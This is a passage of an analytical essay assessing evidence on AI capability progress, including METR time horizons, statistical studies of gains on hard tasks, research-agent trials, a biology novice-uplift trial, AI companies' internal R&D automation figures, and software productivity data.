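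Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take it on, since some would have to leave their jobs. Difficulty also may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat stretch there, which METR's usual method wouldn't detect.

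In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff guesses that by the end of 2026 agents would have a horizon above 100 hours on this sort of task, if anyone could measure it. The post cites agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. These are well-chosen examples with very clear specifications, and they are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed at a random task of the same length.

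METR has begun to test models in other ways. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September with only five tasks, all difficult. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about concepts. (Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR signed off on the final text.)

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of measurements. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT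 Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR only estimated how long the added tasks take, so measurements at the top of the scale now depend even more on experts' guesses.

### Long tasks and messy work

A long task isn't always a deep one. Updating every page of a large website might take a person a month without requiring any difficult decisions. Someone might also find the idea that solves a mathematical problem in an afternoon. METR excludes the most obvious cases of long but shallow work by requiring tasks that can't easily be divided into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that a person can understand only if they remember the earlier ones.

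Completing long tasks shows that a model can keep track of a goal, notice its own mistakes and recover from them over hundreds of steps, which short questions can't test. If earlier models only managed fragments of the job, completing it is decent evidence that the model has crossed a threshold. Like any benchmark with known answers, though, these tasks are poor evidence that a model can produce new ideas.

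METR acknowledges that its tasks are narrow. Its time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for someone with little background, such as a new employee or a freelancer, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

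In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work to argue that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, few require care with a limited resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This second objection matters less for the trend, because if METR's programmers were all twice as slow as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long but the doubling time would be the same.

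The differences from real work are a more serious problem, because they may affect long tasks more than short ones. Looking up a fact is much the same in a test as in an office, but a month-long project at a company usually involves changing requirements, colleagues who disagree and no agreed definition of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic scorer, which can pass a program that no team would accept.

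Time horizons in other subjects show similar trends, but their lengths differ greatly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for tasks such as driving and operating a computer, often from less detailed data. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by factors of a hundred or more. In some areas the measure hardly works. On questions about videos, for example, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of a model's success, so there was no meaningful task length at which success fell to 50%.

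The gap also appears within AI research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records from inside the companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed less than half of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, months after METR had estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and that the gap is widening.

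Some of the gap probably comes from whose working time is counted. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, and METR's hired programmers would need around ten times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI might count as a 30-hour task at METR. That would explain much of the difference in task length, but not the difference in its growth.

How fast the time horizon grows depends on which success rate we choose. If we fit METR's curve to OpenAI's results for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to just over two hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moves, because success rose on longer tasks but the curves imply little change on shorter ones. Fitting a curve to two points is very crude, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than any of the tasks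 used. But it shows how Naam and people who quote the 50% horizon could reach opposite conclusions from similar data.

METR's November update includes work that no automatic scorer can judge. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

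These results are consistent with the suspicion that reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer. But a model could improve from hopeless to nearly good enough and still score zero.

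## Whether gains fall mainly on the hardest tasks

A longer time horizon doesn't show whether a model has improved on every task or mainly on the long ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index and ordinary average scores have the same limitation. To find out whether gains are larger on hard tasks, researchers need each model's result on each task.

Suppose an old model and two new ones take a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, with each level two logits harder than the one before.

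| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| New model A | 95% | 73% | 27% | 65% |
| New model B | 94% | 67% | 35% | 65% |

The two new models would tie on a leaderboard. Model A is one logit better than the old model on all tasks, so its gain is no larger on the hard ones, even though its success rate on them has more than doubled. Model B is 0.7 logits better on the easy and medium tasks. With the same gain on the hard tasks, it would solve 21% of them. It solves 35%, which is about 0.7 logits higher.

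Test designers call this kind of surplus *differential item functioning*, which means that a question is easier for one group than for another group of the same ability. Exam boards look for it when checking whether a question is unfair to some pupils. It is also common when language models take the same test in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 48% of the questions tested in a school maths benchmark, and 32% in MMLU, were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for overall differences between the languages. These shifts can go in either direction, so they may partly cancel out in an average, but they show that a question's difficulty depends partly on the language it is asked in.

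### The move towards longer tasks

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in shape between models released before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and those released from then on. They started with METR's results for about 33 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models of November 2025, and grouped the tasks by how long they take people. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose per year in each group. The predictions come from a Rasch model in which a single ability rises over time and each task's difficulty stays fixed.

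| Human time | Before September 2024 | After | Predicted after | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 | −2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 | −14 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 | −7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 | −2 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 | +1 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 | +8 |

Until September 2024, gains were fastest on tasks of one to four minutes. After that, they were fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, where the rate rose from 6 to 37 points a year. A uniform rise in ability is enough to produce most of this apparent shift to harder work, because the Rasch model also predicts the fastest gains on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, at 38.8 points a year.

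A given rise in ability adds the most percentage points to a model's success rate on tasks it solves about half the time. As models improve, the tasks they solve half the time get longer, so the fastest gains shift to longer tasks.

Tasks of more than four hours are the main exception. Success on them rose by 21 points a year, compared with the 12.9 that the Rasch model predicts. Meng and colleagues treat this excess as a possible shape change, but the largest discrepancy in their table is on tasks of one to four minutes, where success rose 14 points a year more slowly than predicted. We would expect both discrepancies if long tasks separate models more sharply than short ones, because the Rasch model gives every task the same slope. The excess on long tasks could therefore be due to differences between tasks as much as to changes in the models.

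### New models with new harnesses

The remainder could also come from the harness. Evaluators usually run new models with new harnesses, and a harness that keeps better notes or recovers better from errors would probably help most on long tasks. When the model and harness change together, evaluators can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

In METR's data, the move to newer models overlaps almost completely with a change of harness. For tasks of over four hours, Meng and colleagues found only one newer model that had run on a harness METR used both before and after September 2024, and it wasn't a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. Across 134 submissions, the extra gain on hard tasks was 2.3 points a year, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the benchmark has few very hard tasks.

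### Contest problems without a harness

Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench to separate the models from their harnesses. LiveCodeBench is a collection of problems from the programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. A model reads the problem and writes a program, without tools or a harness.

The difficulty labels also come from people, who rated the problems as easy, medium or hard before any model tried them. If the labels were based on older models' failures instead, some problems would count as hard just because those models happened to fail them. Newer models might then seem to have made special progress on hard problems just by failing different ones.

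The study covers 66 models, released between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and 1,055 problems, of which 350 are hard. Meng and colleagues first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then froze that estimate. They used it to predict results on the hard problems:

log-odds of success = slope × ability − difficulty + δ

The last term, δ, applies only to models released from September 2024 on. It measures how much better they did on hard problems than their ability predicts.

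Freezing the estimate of a model's ability is important because success on hard problems would otherwise raise it, and the surplus would seem to disappear. Meng and colleagues simulated results with a true surplus of 0.5 logits, but when they fitted an ordinary statistical model to all the problems together, the apparent surplus was only 0.016 logits.

On the real data, δ was +0.45 logits. Tests on simulated data showed that the method slightly overstates the surplus, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to +0.40. The reported rise from 18% to 25% of hard problems solved comes from adding 0.40 logits to the pooled success rate of all 66 models, which is 18%, not from comparing older and newer models.

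The older models solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt, and the newer ones solved 27.6%. Subtracting 0.40 logits from the newer models' rate would still leave it above 20%, so even on these problems, most of the improvement came from the general rise in ability.

### How firm the surplus is

The size of the surplus depends on the slope chosen for the hard problems. Newer models are stronger on average, so a steeper slope predicts nearly the same results as a surplus does. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate both together, the sign of the surplus depended on the calculation's starting values. They therefore reported the surplus at several fixed slopes.

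| Slope of hard problems relative to the others | Surplus in logits |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 |
| about 1.22 | 0 |

They consider the headline figure conservative because they estimate the real slope at 0.83. But the same kind of fit also gave 0.83 in a simulation where the true slope was 1, so the real slope may well be close to 1. The surplus would vanish if hard problems were about a fifth steeper than the others. The data show no sign of such a difference, but it would be smaller than the one between older and newer benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

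The surplus also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, it falls from +0.45 to +0.15 before the correction, while leaving out any other developer keeps it between +0.44 and +0.55. Meng and colleagues repeatedly redrew the sample of problems and got a 95% interval of +0.16 to +0.67. When they instead redrew whole families of models, such as all of OpenAI's or all of Google's, the uncorrected interval was −0.25 to +0.73. This test is weak because there are only 11 families, but we can't be confident that a developer outside the sample would show the same effect.

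It might be fairer to compare each developer's newer models with its own older ones. This gives a corrected surplus of +0.52, but only four developers have models from both before and after September 2024. Without OpenAI, the surplus drops to +0.19, with an interval that includes zero. There is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI's newer models made an extra gain on hard contest problems, but much weaker evidence that other developers' models did.

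Neither memorisation of the problems by newer models nor older models' need for more tries explains this pattern well. When Meng and colleagues kept only problems published after each model's release, the uncorrected surplus rose to +0.67. Even with ten attempts at each hard problem, older models solved only 7.0%, about a quarter of what newer models solved in one attempt. Longer reasoning within each attempt may still account for much of the change.

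It is also unclear whether the surplus is specific to reasoning models. Their surplus was larger than that of other models released after September 2024, but slightly smaller in an earlier, incomplete version of the data. The surplus grew steadily with release date, by about one logit a year, so the change looks more gradual than sudden.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge trying many versions of the analysis before settling on this one. One version, which gave every result equal weight regardless of the number of attempts behind it, found a surplus of −0.05. When they simulated data with a true surplus of 0.45, the same version gave −0.09. The simulation is a good defence of their choice, but it also shows how much an effect of this size depends on the statistical method.

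Contest problems are short, completely specified and easy to check, so results on them are a poor guide to how models perform on projects that take weeks. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat the test on mathematics contests from 2025, but no contest had results from more than two models released before September 2024. Developers have since withdrawn the leading models of that period, so nobody can run the missing tests. The newest models in the programming data date from July 2025, so the study can't show whether the leading models of 2026 have a surplus on hard problems.

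### Profiles of eighteen abilities

Gains can also differ by kind of task. A model might improve a lot at logic and hardly at all at chemistry, without improving more on the hardest questions in either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method for tracking this that rates every question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, several fields of knowledge and how long a competent person would need to answer.

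Each scale runs from 0, where a question makes no demand of that kind, to 5 and above. In one well-known puzzle, someone moves a marble while a girl is away, and the task is to predict where she will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, the average correlation between its ratings and their agreed ratings was 0.86.

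A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. For instance, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. Adding other models doesn't change this number, but adding a model to the Epoch Capabilities Index can change every score on it.

The scales seem to capture something real, because they help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model, using only the ratings and how easy each question is to guess. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor identified which was which about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On benchmarks left out of its training, the figure was 75%.

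They profiled 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while reasoning models scored higher on logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. On the last two scales, other models generally plateaued at around level 4, but reasoning models still solved some questions above that level. The result for other minds is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it.

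So the switch to reasoning models changed the relative strengths of models' abilities as well as raising their overall level. But the gains were in abilities that earlier models already had to some degree. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, similarly concludes that AI "can reason, but only up to a point", and that the point differs between models.

ADeLe would have trouble detecting a completely new ability because its creators chose the 18 scales in advance. The best sign of one would be a model that kept succeeding on questions where its profile predicted failure. Predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the collection having too few questions hard enough to challenge those models. The collection also has no separate levels above 5, so ability estimates beyond that point are extrapolations.

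### One general ability in 4,000 models

Another approach is factor analysis, a family of methods that infer abilities by finding which scores tend to rise together. Studies that use it disagree about how many abilities language models have. The ADeLe Team cites one study that found three, another that found two and a third that found one. Part of the reason they disagree is that factor analysis can only detect abilities on which models differ, so it misses any ability that every model in a sample has or that none has. People would most want to know about a new ability when the first model acquired it, but factor analysis would have difficulty detecting it then.

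In *AI Cartography*, a much larger study, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models, which anyone can download. They used individual answers to six benchmarks on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models. They preferred a structure with one general ability that affects every benchmark and a smaller ability specific to each. General ability rose reliably with model size. After accounting for general ability, they found that size still helped on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but made almost no difference to the specific abilities behind two difficult reasoning benchmarks.

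Much of what looks like progress in a particular skill may therefore be general improvement. But some training did change the balance between skills. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the instruction-following benchmark than expected from their general ability, and worse than expected on MuSR, a test of looser, multi-step reasoning. A gain on one benchmark and a loss on the other is stronger evidence that the balance changed than two gains of different sizes would be, although the loss on MuSR varied more across the analyses than the instruction-following gain did.

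Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by general ability, after adjusting for who submitted them and how they were tuned. Only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of those in the top tenth remained in the top tenth. A narrow lead in average score is therefore poor evidence of a difference in general ability, and even weaker evidence of a new kind of ability.

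Like Zhou and colleagues, they found that models differ mostly in how strong they are in abilities that many of them share. But a large share of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, and the study compares sizes and training methods, not successive generations of leading models. An ability that first appeared in the strongest commercial models would not have shown up in the results.

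## Research work: trials, expert review and laboratory records

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work for AI agents. Fable 5.1 followed in September and scored 52.6%, according to company figures in R&D World. That is a gain of about 1.2 logits in three months. But in a benchmark, the agent works on a problem that someone else has chosen and can mark. Researchers usually have to decide which experiments would settle a question and when to give up on an approach. Gains on benchmarks may therefore not carry over to whole research projects.

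Agents already do very well at research with a precise goal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude tried to design proteins that attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. The count comes from Anthropic, although two outside laboratories ran the tests.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more open-ended project, in which agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The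 result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Two papers graded by their original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without a scoring rule to aim at. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it started with.

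Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and full web access. It could start helper agents and ask other AI systems to review its drafts. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version from 1 to 6, as a conference reviewer would.

The persona paper got a 2 (reject) and the tables paper a 1 (strong reject). Both reviewers thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly, added little that was new and written almost unreadable papers. The agent working on tables had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

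The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. People had to fix only one technical problem for them, a bug in the harness. Of the 11 study collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and the reviewers recognised some of their own early approaches among them. The problems began when the agents tested these ideas. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. Both agents tried their most ambitious idea first and tested it on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. They abandoned their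 best ideas after a single weak experiment and ended up with duller ones.

An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in each of about fifteen rounds. Its reviews included many of the flaws that the human reviewers later considered fatal, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

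Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use those judgements to train better research agents. Two bad papers aren't enough to tell whether models are better at judging, though, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

This study has several limitations. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same question in their own way. Some of the study's main researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, as they openly say. The harness bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart erased some of what the agent had in memory. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report.

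I doubt these problems explain the rejections. The agents' own reviewer never judged a draft good enough either, and the run with far more restarts didn't fail in a noticeably different way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, the agent found a more realistic dataset but again made no original contribution. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before it could properly test its most promising idea.

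Blind peer review would avoid the reviewers' possible bias, but it is very noisy. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2's developers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That result shows little about how reliably the system does good research.

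The larger limitation for judging progress is the lack of earlier grades to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues measured how good agents were in mid-2026, not how much they had improved. Grades of 1 and 2 are also near the bottom of the scale, so a later model could choose its experiments much better and still be rejected. The study is decent evidence that agents can now do all the engineering in a project like this, and some evidence that they couldn't yet do the rest. GPT-5.3 Codex, an older model, couldn't use the harness effectively in a pilot run. This hints that agents recently crossed a threshold in engineering, although another harness might have suited the older model better.

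### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers need to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't to measure how much it helps them do research, because expert grades don't show this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

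For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without instructions or human help. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Governments and AI companies worry that models could help novices do this, partly because leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests.

The trial mainly measured how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is one person, so the result doesn't suggest that models made people worse. It also doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, because a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%.

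Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that language models would multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given their data and assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) and 2.62, and about an 86% chance that the models provide any benefit.

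For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If about 6.6% of novices finish with the internet alone, roughly 5% to 16% would finish with a language model. So the language model probably gave a modest benefit, and a tenfold one is very unlikely. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after the planned one was inconclusive, which is a reason to give it less weight.

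Participants with language models got further even when they didn't finish. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. But in the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Participants with models ordered their first materials earlier, yet were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for work that depends heavily on handling equipment.

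The trial used models from mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. It can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Far higher scores on biology tests wouldn't settle that either, because high scores on such tests had not led to many more completed workflows in 2025. The most useful next step would be to repeat the tasks with newer models.

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI caused a difference, but they take so long that the models are usually out of date when the results appear. Trials of programmers have this problem too. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks, and found that the developers took 19% longer when they used AI. Dubach, who reviews the evidence on coding tools, reports that METR's later estimates aren't reliable enough to show how much the tools help now.

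### Records from inside AI companies

Companies that build AI can publish much newer evidence about their own research, although outsiders can rarely check it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

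If the original code took 100 minutes to run, Opus 4's version would take 33 minutes and Mythos Preview's less than two. Mythos Preview's speed-up is 17 times as large as Opus 4's, but the time saved rises only from 67 minutes to 98. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the result doesn't mean real training became 52 times faster. Comparing the models is still informative because the task stayed the same. It shows a large improvement on one narrow kind of work, in which the goal is fixed and the agent can measure every attempt.

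Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed several models the work so far and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

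These were moments when the person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude may be getting better at choosing what to try next, but a competent researcher who is choosing well still seems well ahead. That fits what happened to the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area. Anthropic based the index on internal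 messages and documents, which its own models rated.

A fairly small improvement, rather than a change in kind, could produce the jump from 1% to 26%. If a lot of work in February was just short of the "leads" level because people gave slightly too much direction, Claude would have needed only a little more independence to reach that level. More than 90% of the work is now at this level or the one below, where Claude does large portions under close direction, so how the raters distinguish the two levels matters a lot.

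AI's share of work can also rise because the total amount of work grows. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, of which AI leads one. If the company then adds 34 tasks that nobody would have done before and lets AI lead them all, AI leads 35 of 134, or 26%, without taking over any of the original work. Something like this happens at Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes are valuable, but without AI, probably nobody would have spent four years making them.

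It would help if outsiders could check the ratings. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own staff.

OpenAI claimed in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim doesn't cover how often the system succeeds. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

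OpenAI's records also show that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Attendance had fallen at some teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. This is fairly good evidence that agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting, since people don't usually stop asking for help they still need. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

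OpenAI's task records look nearly flat by Naam's stricter standard, an 80% success rate. That is probably the better standard for handing over a whole project, because a researcher who gets five bad results from ten delegated steps has to find out which five are bad.

Outsiders have criticised Anthropic's claims from both directions. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, says the company has shown only faster coding under human control. That fairly describes much of its evidence, but not the agents that designed their own experiments on supervision. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

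### From more code to more software

Software development provides the best evidence so far of how a gain changes between the first step of a project and the last. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew after developers adopted all three kinds of tool in the study, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

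| Output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain is 180% if measured by commits but only 30% by releases. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

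Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. Perhaps the extra apps aren't very good, or people need more time to discover them.

This wasn't a randomised trial, so developers who chose to adopt AI tools may have been about to get busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out, for example by checking that the two groups' activity had followed similar trends beforehand. Releases also vary in size, and developers may be putting more work into each one. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use. Even so, a drop from 17 times to 1.3 times is too large for these problems to explain easily.

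Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide whether to release it. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with new human effort. The data suggest an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for missing human effort. If the two count equally at a given stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

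output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this example, which gives code and review invented equal weights, output is 1 when both inputs are 1. Doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%, because the reviewers are already doing all they can. The same thing happens at the next stage, so a gain can shrink several times before it reaches a customer.

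### Why large gains on parts can leave projects slow

Anthropic describes the same problem with a rule from computing called *Amdahl's law*. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then the project as a whole speeds up by this much:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here are some results for speed-ups of 3 and 52 times, borrowing the two numbers from Anthropic's training-code test purely as examples.

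| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 3 times as fast | AI is 52 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times | 14.6 times | 20 times |

If AI can help with only half of the work, the project can never go more than twice as fast. A developer could therefore build a far better model and see little change in the project's speed. Anthropic says that human code review has already become such a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, and says computing power is another limit.

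Amdahl's law covers only time and assumes that the finished work is good enough. But one bad part can make a paper fail even if the rest is good. Suppose an agent completes the engineering in 50% of projects and makes sound research decisions in 10%. If the two are independent, it produces a sound project 5% of the time, and perfecting the engineering would raise that only to 10%. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were roughly in this position. Their engineering was excellent, but there was little reason to run their experiments.

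There is little sign so far that AI assistance has changed the overall pace of AI progress. If it had doubled how fast companies improve their models, we might expect the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to climb faster in 2026 than in 2025. By September they hadn't, and GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the existing trend. This is weak evidence, because progress might have slowed without AI help, and research can take months to show up in a released model. A faster climb wouldn't prove that AI assistance was the cause either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that the strength of Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain.

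The same arithmetic also means we shouldn't expect projects to speed up smoothly. If AI already does 80% of the work almost instantly, doing half of the rest just as quickly would roughly double the project's speed. A modest improvement in research judgement could therefore matter more than another huge improvement in coding, even if it barely raised the average benchmark score.

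## Decision tasks: forecasting, running a business and strategy games

A decision is harder to judge than the answer to a maths problem, which we can mark as soon as a model gives it. The results of a decision may take months to arrive and depend partly on luck. A shopkeeper who stocks up on umbrellas before an unusually dry autumn may lose money on a sensible choice, while a rival who forgot to order any avoids the loss. We can't rerun the autumn to see how each choice usually turns out.

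Scoring many decisions reduces this problem, because the luck mostly cancels out. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for forecasts, because a forecaster can give a probability for each of hundreds of events.

### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% gets one of two scores:

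- The event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- The event doesn't happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

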